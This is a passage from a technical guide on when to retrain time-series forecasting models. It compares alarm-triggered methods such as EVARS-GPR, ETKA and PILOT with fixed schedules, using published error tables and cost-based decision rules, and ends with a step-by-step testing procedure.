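They then tested the algorithm on ten real series, using the settings from the simulations. For each series, they built the model on the first 80% of the data and forecast the rest one step at a time. They classified five of the series as having a scale change in the test period. They compared the algorithm with responses to an alarm that need little computation and with refits on a fixed schedule.

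The alternatives that needed little computation were to multiply the old model's forecasts by the scaling factor, to refit on the data without rescaling, and to refit on the last season alone. EVARS-GPR had a lower RMSE than all of them on the five series, by at least 20.8% on average.

Multiplying the forecasts to rescale them is the quickest correction after an alarm, but it can make them less accurate than leaving the model unchanged. On CashierData, the retailer's potted-plant series, it gave an RMSE of 2,266.57, compared with 1,351.43 for the unchanged model and 1,125.34 for EVARS-GPR.

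The table compares EVARS-GPR with a model that is never updated and with the scheduled refits. The moving-window method refits at every step, drops the oldest observation each time and corrects the forecast for its recent bias. Results are RMSEs in the units of each series.

| Series | Test forecasts | No updates | EVARS-GPR | Refit every step | Refit every second step | Moving window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
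| CashierData: potted-plant sales, weekly | 39 | 1,351.43 | 1,125.34 | 1,119.23 | 1,185.82 | 1,098.16 |
| DrugSales: diabetes drugs, monthly | 41 | 6.15 | 2.75 | 2.44 | 2.54 | 2.86 |
| AirPassengers: US airlines, monthly | 29 | 171.58 | 93.88 | 69.06 | 74.28 | 72.27 |
| MaunaLoa: carbon dioxide in the air, monthly | 150 | 34.37 | 27.96 | 11.12 | 12.60 | 9.88 |
| VisitorNights: Australian tourism, quarterly | 14 | 10.97 | 5.11 | 5.08 | 5.21 | 5.85 |

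EVARS-GPR improved on the unadapted model every time, by 17% to 55%. The scheduled refits were more accurate than EVARS-GPR in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The difference was small on CashierData, DrugSales and VisitorNights, but on AirPassengers EVARS-GPR's RMSE was 36% higher than that of refitting at every step. On MaunaLoa, its RMSE was more than twice that of any scheduled method.

EVARS-GPR used much less processor time. Refitting every second step took between about 3.6 and 250 times as long, depending on the series. The saving was largest on MaunaLoa, where its forecasts were also furthest behind. Some of the saving may come from refitting on less data, as well as less often. EVARS-GPR limits the history to ten seasons, or 120 months, while the full MaunaLoa series has 751. By the cubic rule, refitting on 120 months takes less than a hundredth of the work of refitting on 600 or more.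 Scheduled refits on only the last ten years might therefore have been nearly as fast, but the comparison didn't include them.

These series are also very short. The longest has 751 observations, and the VisitorNights result is based on only about 14 forecasts, so a difference between 5.11 and 5.08 is not meaningful. For a single series this short, even the schedule that needs the most computation is practical. Reducing computation matters more for a company with thousands of products.

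#### Growth instead of a jump

CashierData has the clearest abrupt shift. Air travel and carbon dioxide grew gradually over many years, which probably explains much of EVARS-GPR's weaker performance on those two series.

Suppose a monthly series grows by 10% a year. The latest values are then about 1.15 times the average of the two previous years, which is enough for a refit. A year later, the factor is still about 1.15, so Step 4 finds no change and blocks any further refit, although the series has grown by another 10%. A single multiplier also can't bring every past year to the current level, because each year starts from a different one. It makes last year's values nearly 5% too high and those from five years ago almost 30% too low.

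Carbon dioxide rises by only about half a percent a year, which gives a factor near 1.01, far below the threshold. By this calculation, EVARS-GPR should never have refitted on MaunaLoa. But its RMSE was lower than the unadapted model's, so it must have refitted at least once, and the reason isn't clear from the published settings.

### What rescaling the history adds

A Gaussian process regression forecast is linear in the training targets, so if every target is 1.5 times as large and the covariates stay the same, the forecast is also 1.5 times as large. Re-estimating the kernel and noise variances doesn't change this, because both grow by a factor of 1.5². The result is exact for the standard model, whose prior mean is zero, and approximate if the software first subtracts a fixed average.

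Refitting on a uniformly rescaled history is therefore the same as refitting on the original history and multiplying the forecasts. The multiplication alone can't explain why EVARS-GPR did so much better on CashierData than the rescaled forecasts of the old model. The remaining differences are that EVARS-GPR's model was refitted on the latest data, and perhaps that the two methods changed their factors at different times. Haselbeck and Grimm didn't test a plain refit followed by multiplication, which would have separated these effects.

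Covariates computed from the target's past values may also have contributed. Depending on the series, these included earlier values, values from the previous season, and recent averages and maximums. A model with such covariates partly follows a rise by itself, so multiplying its forecasts can make them too high, just as multiplying raised the autoregression's forecast from 140 to 210 when the right answer was 150.

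Refitting on rescaled targets doesn't remove this risk, because EVARS-GPR leaves the covariates at their old scale. Suppose the shop's model uses last Thursday's sales to forecast this Thursday's. In the original data, sales of 100 usually follow sales of 100, but after the rescaling the model learns that 150 follows 100. A week later, last Thursday's sales are 150, and if the model has learned the ratio, it forecasts 225. With a squared-exponential kernel, the forecast could instead be too low. If 150 is far from every covariate value in the training data, the kernel values are close to zero and the training data contribute almost nothing to the forecast.

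The obvious remedy is to multiply the lagged targets in the training data by the same factor as the targets. The model then learns that a target of 150 follows a lagged value of 150. Covariates such as temperature and holidays should stay as they are. The experiments didn't include this remedy, so they don't show how much it would help.

### EVARS-GPR+

When an alarm fails the check in step 4, EVARS-GPR does nothing. Haselbeck later added a second kind of refit for these cases and called the result EVARS-GPR+. This refit uses the history from the last rescaling and all the observations since then, left at their original size.

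On MaunaLoa, this reduced the RMSE from 27.96 to 11.25, about the same as refitting at every step. On CashierData, the RMSE fell from 1,125.34 to 1,094.77, the lowest of any method in the comparison. The RMSE rose by 1% on AirPassengers and stayed the same on the other two series with a scale change.

On MaunaLoa, ChangeFinder must have raised alarms that the original algorithm's 10% check rejected, because EVARS-GPR+ uses the same detector with the same settings and makes its extra refits only after an alarm. Haselbeck suggests that ChangeFinder probably missed some of the changes there, but for small or gradual changes, ignoring alarms seems to have done more damage than missing changes.

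EVARS-GPR correctly did not update the model on the five series without a scale change, so its results there equal those with no updates.

| Series | No updates, and EVARS-GPR | EVARS-GPR+ | Refit every step | Refit every second step | Moving window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champagne sales | 1,158.26 | 1,158.26 | 1,096.10 | 1,098.79 | 1,369.95 |
| Foreign tourists in India | 90,707 | 90,707 | 92,084 | 73,925 | 190,763 |
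| Milk per cow | 15.16 | 12.01 | 10.69 | 11.09 | 8.31 |
| Australian beer production | 16.88 | 14.98 | 14.54 | 14.53 | 18.82 |
| Accidental deaths in the US | 276.72 | 260.80 | 261.07 | 263.98 | 253.81 |

EVARS-GPR+ reduced the error on three of the five series by 6% to 21%. The alarms on these series were useful even though the scale had not changed, because the model was out of date. The moving window was the best method on two series and the worst on the other three. On Indian tourism, its error was more than double that of the unadapted model. That test has only about ten quarterly forecasts, but it suggests that constant updating can also make forecasts worse.

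The extension doesn't fix the shop's problem with weekly seasons. The factor's fall from 1.5 to 1.2 passes the 10% check, so EVARS-GPR+ would still rescale the original history by the wrong amount. The comparison also covers only accuracy, but each extra refit takes processor time, and there may have been many on MaunaLoa.

### ETKA

A kernel chosen for one pattern can become unsuitable when the pattern changes. For example, if customers start shopping every two weeks instead of every week, rescaling past sales won't produce the new rhythm. Haselbeck, Jan Hüwel and two colleagues developed ETKA (event-triggered kernel adjustments) for such changes, and it searches for a new kernel after an alarm.

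ETKA monitors the absolute forecast errors with a version of CUSUM:

sₜ = max(0, sₜ₋₁ + |yₜ − ŷₜ| − 2δσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's noise, and δ sets how much error to tolerate. With the chosen value of 0.5, an error adds to the score only if it exceeds one standard deviation. The alarm is triggered when the score passes 5 standard deviations of the series itself. If the shop's forecasts stayed at the old level, its average errors would push the score to this threshold on Friday, two days later than with the ordinary CUSUM.

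After an alarm, ETKA takes the most recent fifth of the data and tries adding a simple kernel to the current one, multiplying the two, or replacing or removing one part of the current kernel. It keeps the version under which the recent data are most probable. Starting from the current kernel usually takes less time than building a new one.

The experiments compared ETKA with two alternatives. One ran the same kernel search three times at equal intervals, and the other re-estimated the existing kernel's settings after alarms. On 24 simulated series, ETKA's mean absolute error was on average 17% lower than the first alternative's and 16% lower than the second's. ETKA did better after abrupt changes, including those in the size of the swings, than after slow ones.

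The advantage was much smaller on 14 real series. ETKA's error was 2.7% lower on average than with the scheduled searches and 6.2% lower than with the old kernel, but results varied widely between series. Compared with the scheduled searches, it was 12.5% less accurate for internet traffic and 21% more accurate for airline passengers, where it detected two changes. ETKA took 42% longer on average than the three scheduled searches and about nine times as long as keeping the old kernel.

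In the simulations, making the detector less sensitive by raising δ to 0.7 and the threshold to 7 cut ETKA's running time by 31% but increased its error by 8%.

Haselbeck and his colleagues didn't compare ETKA directly with EVARS-GPR. ETKA's kernel search seems unnecessary for a pure scale shift, since the weekly pattern is still correct and only its size has changed. Haselbeck proposes identifying the type of change before choosing between the two methods, but leaves reliable identification to future research.

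### Use with other models

Only the refit in step 5 depends on the forecasting model, so EVARS-GPR could in principle use any other kind of model. Haselbeck reports that early experiments with other models, and with settings chosen separately for each dataset, had "limited success". ForeTiS, the same group's forecasting software, offers EVARS-GPR only as a version of its Gaussian process model, according to the documentation page *Gaussian Process Regression*.

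The group later compared 15 forecasting models for garden retailing in *Forecasting seasonally fluctuating sales of perishable products in the horticultural industry* (Eiglsperger, Haselbeck and colleagues, 2024). This time a different model, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting), was particularly accurate. Frequent updates made almost no difference to accuracy. This agrees with Zanotti's results for large collections of retail series, but neither set of results is much evidence about the occasional product whose sales suddenly jump.

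For boosted trees, rescaling the history would raise the largest target in the training data and with it the practical ceiling on the forecasts. But multiplying every target by the same factor also just multiplies the forecasts of a regression tree whose leaves contain averages. A refit therefore gains more if it combines rescaled sales from before the change with unscaled sales from after it, as EVARS-GPR+ does after smaller changes. The new observations can then correct a poor estimate of the factor, and the shop can refit each week without multiplying its latest sales twice.

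## Choosing between scheduled and triggered retraining

An alarm means that something has probably changed, but retraining pays only if the better forecasts are worth more than the retraining costs. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, gives a rule for the decision. The forecaster should act when

q · K · c_B > c_R

Here q is the probability that the current model is wrong in a way that matters, K is the number of periods the problem would last, c_B is the loss per period that acting would avoid, and c_R is the cost of acting.

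Suppose the shop's stale forecasts cost it £50 a day and would stay wrong for ten days, while retraining costs £200. If q is 0.6, the expected saving is 0.6 × 10 × 50 = £300, so the shop should retrain. If q is 0.3, the expected saving is £150, so the shop should wait. The break-even value of q is 200/500 = 0.4.

### From an alarm to a decision

The shop can estimate q from the share of its detector's alarms that are real. CUSUM with a threshold of 5 gives about 0.8 false alarms a year. If there is one real shift a year, 56% of alarms are real, enough to justify retraining. With a threshold of 4, false alarms rise to about 2.2 a year and only 32% of alarms are real, so the shop should wait for another day or two of forecast errors before deciding. Katz's rule covers only the next decision, so it leaves out the value of this extra information.

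K counts only the days on which the new model would be live and the old one would still be wrong. If staff need four of the ten days to check and deploy the new model, the expected saving at q = 0.6 falls from £300 to £180, which is less than the cost. If a scheduled retraining is due in three days anyway, the saving is at most £90.

The avoidable loss, c_B, depends on how the shop retrains. Refitting a simple average on two years of old data and one new week would save about 50p a day instead of £50, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the shop were certain that a shift had occurred.

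The cost of retraining includes computing, staff time, checks and the risk that the new model is worse. In an example from *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026), an engineer's time and an allowance for deployment risk bring the cost to around $1,000. If stale forecasts cost $500 a day, retraining saves money when the problem would otherwise last more than two days. Katz recommends halving and doubling each cost to see whether the decision changes. In the shop's case, at q = 0.6, waiting becomes the better choice if the cost of retraining doubles or the daily loss halves.

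A correction that is cheap and easy to undo needs less evidence. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, writes the break-even probability as

c_churn / (c_churn + c_wait)

where c_churn is the extra cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and c_wait is the extra cost of waiting when the model is stale. For retraining, these are £200 and 500 − 200 = £300, which again gives 0.4. Now suppose that multiplying the forecasts by a scaling factor takes £20 of staff time, and that a mistaken correction costs another £150 before the shop reverses it. If a justified correction avoids the same £500 loss, the break-even probability is 170/(170 + 480) = 0.26. At q = 0.3, the shop should therefore rescale its forecasts but not yet retrain.

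Retraining after every alarm can do harm. In *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025) ran 525 simulations with data from 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 German buildings. They trained models on one year of data and, for the following year, compared leaving each model unchanged with retraining it whenever a detector found a rise in its errors. The table covers the 12 combinations of three models and four detectors.

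| Device | Combinations that reduced the error | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exchangers | 12 of 12 | 9% to 36% better |
| Air handling units | 8 of 12 | 75% worse to 26% better |
| Boilers | 2 of 12 | 37% worse to 8% better |

The boiler models were already accurate, and Derzsi and colleagues suggest that retraining can be counterproductive when the original model captures the main patterns. The choice of retraining data probably contributed, because each retraining used only the data since the previous alarm. This sometimes meant replacing a model based on a full heating season with one based on as little as 28 days.

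### Rate matching

If a trigger retrains a model nine times, a schedule retrains it five times, and the trigger gives better forecasts, its retraining may have been better timed, or the model may have benefited from more retraining. Comparing the trigger with a schedule that retrains equally often, which Katz calls rate matching, separates the two explanations.

Katz studied when to re-select the form of an exponential smoothing model, using 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Every policy refitted the parameters each month, so the results don't show what happens when a forecaster leaves a model completely unchanged. The table gives the results for forecasts up to three months ahead, over 36 successive months.

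| When the form is re-selected | Searches per series | Error relative to monthly searches | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 36 | 1.0000 | 100% |
| Every 4 months | 9 | 1.0000 | 28% |
| Every 8 months | 5 | 1.0006 | 17% |
| After a tracking-signal alarm, or after 8 months | 8.97 | 0.9998 | 27% |
| After a score-gap alarm, or after 8 months | 5.10 | 1.0022 | 28% |
| Only at the start | 1 | 1.0087 | 6% |

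The tracking signal is a classic monitoring statistic that divides a smoothed average of the forecast errors by a smoothed average of their absolute values. It is close to 1 or −1 when nearly all recent errors have the same sign. In the table, the policy that uses it looks slightly better than searching every eight months, but it made almost twice as many searches. It had no advantage over searching every four months, which took nine searches, at any horizon from three to 18 months.

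The reason is that the signal restarts from the first new error after each search and can raise an alarm after three errors. If all three have the same sign, the ratio is exactly 1 or −1, well beyond the limit of 0.6. With independent errors, this happens by chance a quarter of the time, so the signal behaved much like a schedule with irregular intervals.

The score-gap alarm uses better evidence. Every six months, it fits the current form and the alternatives to the older data and compares their forecasts for the latest 12 months. It raises an alarm if the best alternative's MASE is more than 0.8 lower than the current form's. The alarm policy in the table then adopts that alternative. Its three-month forecasts were slightly worse than those from the eight-month schedule.

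Katz also tried keeping the alarm but choosing the new form by a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity, applied to all 36 months of training data. This version beat the eight-month schedule at all five horizons tested, with almost the same number of searches (5.09 against 5.00). The timing therefore helped, but the gain was tiny. At 18 months, the MASE was 1.1841 instead of 1.1858.

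The schedule of every four months also reached 1.1841, in slightly less computing time, because checking for the alarm takes about as much work as a search. Since the alarm reduces interventions but saves hardly any computation, it is mainly useful when each change to a live model needs approval or disrupts planning.

No policy could gain much on these series, because exponential smoothing follows a new level by itself and the monthly refits helped it further. Katz also chose the alarm thresholds on the same data he used for the final comparisons, so differences this small need confirmation on other series.

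### ING's servers

*Prepared for the Unknown* compares alarm-triggered retraining with monthly retraining on 16 series of processor and memory use from eight machines at ING. Boosted trees forecast the next two weeks of each series. Under the alarm policy, the researchers checked at the end of each week whether FEDD had found a change in the series' summary features and, if it had, retrained the model on all the data so far.

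The alarms reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Compared with monthly retraining, the MASE ranged from 19.2% worse to 6.7% better. It improved on seven series, worsened on eight and stayed the same on one. On average it worsened by 0.8%, but without Machine 3 it would have improved by about 0.9%.

Forecasts for both of Machine 3's series were worse when alarms triggered retraining, by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. Changes in the machine's data were sudden, short and frequent. FEDD pauses after each alarm and probably missed a large change during one pause. The first retraining also came so soon after a change that the training data contained too little of the new pattern. The paper proposes retraining machines like this one on a schedule and the others after alarms, but doesn't test this combination.

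The experiment did not test a fixed schedule that retrained about as often as the alarms did. The alarms led to between a third and a half as many retrainings as the monthly schedule, so the natural comparison would be with retraining every two or three months. That might have worked as well as the alarms for most machines, because many of the models stayed fairly accurate without any retraining. The series also covered only about nine months, with ten weeks set aside for the first model, which left room for only six or seven monthly retrainings.

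ING has a practical reason not to retrain as soon as an alarm goes off. A data scientist has to check each new model before it goes live, and an alarm may go off at night or at the weekend.

### PILOT, CARA and UPF

PILOT, a retraining trigger built by Kwak and colleagues, uses a small neural network to predict how much the forecasting model's average squared error over the next 48 hours will exceed that over the previous 48. It retrains the model when this prediction is more than one standard deviation above its usual value, but never within 100 hours of the last retraining.

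Kwak and colleagues tested PILOT on eight public datasets with three forecasting models. They compared it with a schedule whose interval they had tuned, with ADWIN, and with three other triggers:

- KSWIN looks for any difference between the distributions of recent and earlier errors.
- CARA retrains when the estimated loss from keeping the old model exceeds the cost of retraining.
- UPF forecasts how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be, then compares the total costs.

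The table gives each policy's average rank across the eight datasets, where 1 is the best possible and 7 the worst.

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 |
| Schedule | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| ADWIN | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 |
| KSWIN | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 |
| UPF | 4.15 | 4.92 | 3.73 |
| CARA | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| No retraining | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 |

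PILOT ranked first with every model, but its gains over the schedule were mostly small. With DLinear, the two policies' mean squared errors differed by less than 1.2% on every dataset. With iTransformer, PILOT was 5.5% better on one set of electrical transformer temperatures and 12.5% worse on exchange rates, where it also did worse than no retraining. With TimesNet, it had no statistically significant advantage over the schedule, ADWIN, KSWIN or UPF.

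The schedule beat every trigger except PILOT in 11 of the 12 comparisons of average rank. One reason may be that the older detectors timed retraining hardly any better than the schedule did. Kwak and colleagues measured the share of retrainings that came when the errors of an unchanged model were about to rise. It was 48% for the schedule, 52% for ADWIN, 51% for KSWIN, 44% for UPF, 59% for CARA and 71% for PILOT. However, CARA missed more than three-quarters of the periods in which errors rose.

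Kwak and colleagues also used DLinear to compare PILOT with the same number of evenly spaced retrainings, and PILOT was more accurate on seven of the eight datasets. On the ETTh1 temperature data, about 17 evenly spaced retrainings gave an error of 0.562, while the tuned schedule, which is also evenly spaced, gave 0.451 with 16. One extra retraining can hardly explain such a large difference, so some other part of the setup probably differed. PILOT's own error was 0.450, practically the same as the tuned schedule's.

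#### Why UPF did better in its own tests

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced UPF and reported that it had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven classification datasets. CARA was slightly better on the seventh.

A test on electricity prices shows the advantage of taking the retraining cost into account. When this cost was high, UPF retrained an average of 0.1 times per trial, and its total cost was 2.69, close to the 2.68 achievable with perfect knowledge of the future. When the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average. The stricter of two ADWIN versions averaged one retraining per trial in both cases because it cannot take this cost into account. Its total cost was 3.27 when the retraining cost was high.

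Kwak and colleagues ranked the policies on forecast accuracy alone, so UPF got almost no credit for avoiding resource-intensive retraining. They also had to adapt UPF from classification accuracy to squared forecast errors, which have no upper limit and may be harder to predict.

Regol and colleagues also derive a quick check on whether retraining can ever pay. Over T review periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

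T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one more period of data can change the model's error rate. With 12 monthly reviews, α = 2 and L = 0.01, the square root is 14.1, so the result is negative and retraining can't reduce the total cost. If an abrupt shift raises L to 0.3, the limit rises to nine retrainings. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the best number of retrainings could still be much lower.

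### Limited budgets and deployment delay

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) limited the number of retrainings and added a delay before each new model went live. All 3,933 runs used classification tasks, such as recognising network attacks or predicting loan defaults, so the results may not carry over exactly to forecasting.

The main experiments used artificial streams of 10,000 observations, with drift starting halfway through. The budgets were 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the delays ranged from 11 to 520 observations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings. In recurring drift, the rule linking inputs to answers switched back and forth every 1,000 observations.

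| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when the error rate passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat the alarms by about 9 percentage points after abrupt drift, and by 10 to 16 points after gradual drift. The alarms did better under recurring drift, but the threshold alarm's 4-point lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.14).

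The threshold alarm often used up its retraining budget before the drift. With a delay of 11 observations, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift, equal to the average of the three budgets, and never retrained afterwards.

Poor tuning helps explain this. Dasari measured a normal error rate of 23.8% and set the alarm to go off when the rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%. By chance alone, the error rate over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal and frequent false alarms were inevitable. A higher threshold might have saved most of the budget for the real change.

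A longer delay improved this policy. No new retraining could start while another was in progress, so a delay of 520 observations kept many false alarms from triggering retraining. Accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because some of the budget was left when the drift occurred.

ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual drift, it used only 30% of its budget, because the error rate rose too slowly to create a clear difference between older and newer data. With the longest of the main delays, it used 23% across all types of drift.

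Delay can also prevent a schedule from using all its planned retrainings. Spreading 20 retrainings over 10,000 observations means starting one every 500. If each takes 520 observations to go live, the next is due before the last has finished, and only about ten take place. After abrupt or gradual drift, a long delay made the schedule's results less than 1 point worse. Under recurring drift, it made them 4.9 points worse because an outdated model stayed in use for half of each phase.

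When the model also learned a little from every new observation, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, even between retraining and no retraining. The same probably applies to exponential smoothing, but not to the shop's weekday model, which stays fixed between retrainings.

### DriftGuard's cost estimate

*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) estimates the value of alarms to a retailer. The system raises an alarm when at least three of its four detectors agree, then retrains only the worst-affected 15% to 20% of models. In tests on the Walmart sales data from the M5 competition, it detected 97.8% of the changes, after an average of 4.2 days.

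They put the annual inventory cost at $10.2 million with accurate forecasts, $14.3 million with undetected drift and $10.6 million after retraining. The computing cost was $9,600, and they report a return of up to 417 times this amount. By their formula, the $3.7 million saved by retraining gives a return of about 384 times.

The estimate depends on several favourable assumptions:

- Alam and colleagues created the drift themselves by altering the sales of a random fifth of the products, for example by multiplying them by 0.8. The changes were therefore large, and their starting date was known.
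- A simple inventory model converts forecast errors into money, with a cost ratio of 0.7 for running out of stock and 0.3 for holding too much.
- The saving assumes that drift would otherwise go uncorrected for a whole year. With retraining every three months, a single shift would wait only six weeks on average, which reduces the saving to less than $0.5 million.
- The only cost of retraining is computing. If each of the roughly 4,600 to 6,100 retrained models needed four hours of checks at $150 an hour, the checks would cost $2.7 million to $3.7 million and use up most or all of the saving. A retailer would check models in batches, but staff time could still easily exceed $9,600.

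The reported accuracy is also hard to believe. An average error of 1.31 units and a percentage error of 4.8% imply sales of about 27 units a day per series, far more than most products in the M5 data sell. Faster detection probably saves money, but the paper doesn't compare retraining after alarms with retraining on a schedule, so it gives no reliable figure for the savings.

### Why the results differ

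Triggers do better in experiments that include the cost of retraining than in those that measure only accuracy. In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, Katz simulated a small regression model that stayed fixed between retrainings, and added the cost of each retraining to the loss from stale forecasts. His trigger compared the live model with a copy that kept learning. Its total was lower than a tuned schedule's in all 72 scenarios with a change, by 32% on average, but only 2.5% lower than a tuned CUSUM's.

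Several conditions in that simulation favored triggers. Retraining was unlimited, and each new model went live after one period. Katz also tuned the triggers on simulated data from the same process as the test data, whereas Dasari's threshold alarm ran on streams with different random noise. When Katz assigned a much lower cost to retraining, his trigger beat the schedule in only 48 of the 72 scenarios.

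The better policy also depends on how regularly changes occur. In Katz's theory, a fixed schedule is best when evidence against every model builds up at the same steady rate. He tested this with simulated monthly series whose form changed four times. When the changes came exactly 24 months apart, re-selecting the form every eight months gave a MASE 0.085 lower than the score-gap alarm did. When each change could move by up to four months, the two policies performed about the same. When each could move by up to 12 months, the alarm's MASE was 0.125 lower.

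The kind of change mattered just as much. After a sudden level shift, re-selecting the form every month worked best, and the score-gap alarm did worse than the eight-month schedule. That alarm checked only twice a year, so the result is weak evidence about how a daily CUSUM would perform. When the series contained outliers instead, the alarm beat the schedule because it usually left the model unchanged, while scheduled re-selection kept producing new forms based on distorted data.

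False alarms and missed shifts can also reverse the result. The table extends the shop example. It assumes that one 50% shift happens each year and that retraining fully corrects the forecasts. Retraining still costs £200, and each day of stale forecasts costs £50.

| Policy | Retrainings a year | Stale days a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed schedule, every 54 days | 6.8 | 27 | £2,700 |
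| CUSUM, independent errors | 1.8 | 3 | £510 |
| CUSUM, correlated errors with no correction | 17 | 3 | £3,550 |
| CUSUM that misses one shift in ten | 1.7 | 39 | £2,300 |
| The same, plus retraining every six months | 3.7 | 12 | £1,330 |

A well-tuned alarm costs far less than the best schedule, but if correlated errors cause false alarms, it becomes the most expensive policy. In the fourth row, a missed shift stays uncorrected for a year. Adding a retraining every six months costs £400 but reduces the cost of stale forecasts by more than £800, which is the main argument for combining an alarm with an infrequent schedule.

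A week's deployment delay adds £350 to every row, so it doesn't change their order when shifts last. The delay matters more when shifts are short. If a shift lasts ten days, and retraining takes three days to trigger and seven to deploy, the new model goes live just as sales return to normal and its forecasts become wrong.

More frequent shifts do not by themselves favour a schedule. With six lasting shifts a year, the best schedule would cost about £6,600, while even the CUSUM with correlated errors would cost only £5,300. Triggered retraining did badly for ING's Machine 3 because the detector stopped monitoring for weeks after each alarm. A detector that restarts immediately would avoid that gap, but each retraining would still need enough data from after the change.

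### Choosing a policy and testing it

Katz recommends retraining on an infrequent schedule by default and adding an alarm where changing a live model is expensive. An alarm is also worth considering for a target whose scale can shift abruptly, if waiting for the next scheduled retraining would cost more than the extra monitoring and false alarms. The following procedure tests this on past data.

1. Estimate the daily cost of stale forecasts, the full cost of retraining and the time a new model takes to go live. Calculate the break-even probability, then halve and double each cost. If the decision changes, improve the estimates that matter most.

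2. Replay at least a year of past forecasts with no retraining, then with retraining every week, month, quarter and half-year. Use only the data that would have been available on each date. The schedule with the lowest total cost is the one an alarm has to beat.

3. Make sure that the interval between scheduled retrainings is longer than the time a new model takes to go live. Otherwise some retrainings will never start.

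4. Tune the alarm on a stable period, following the calibration procedure for detectors. Leave it out for series whose changes are so short that a new model would usually arrive too late.

5. Decide what happens after an alarm. For a probable scale shift, rescale the forecasts first, and retrain once the probability of a real shift passes the break-even point and there are enough new data. If the number of retrainings is limited, reserve some for later in the year and set a minimum gap between them.

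6. Replay the schedule, the alarm and a combination of the two on the same data. Include quiet periods, known disruptions and artificial scale shifts, and apply the real deployment delay to every policy.

7. Compare the alarm with an evenly spaced schedule that retrains equally often. Try several starting dates for the schedule and average the results, because a single schedule may happen to retrain just after a shift. If the alarm does no better, its timing adds nothing and a schedule is simpler.

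8. Compare total costs, including monitoring and staff time, as well as accuracy. Look at each series separately, because a good average can hide a Machine 3. Different series can have different policies.

9. Choose the simplest policy whose cost is close to the lowest, and test it once on a later period that played no part in the earlier steps. Repeat the comparison if the model, the deployment delay or the costs change substantially.
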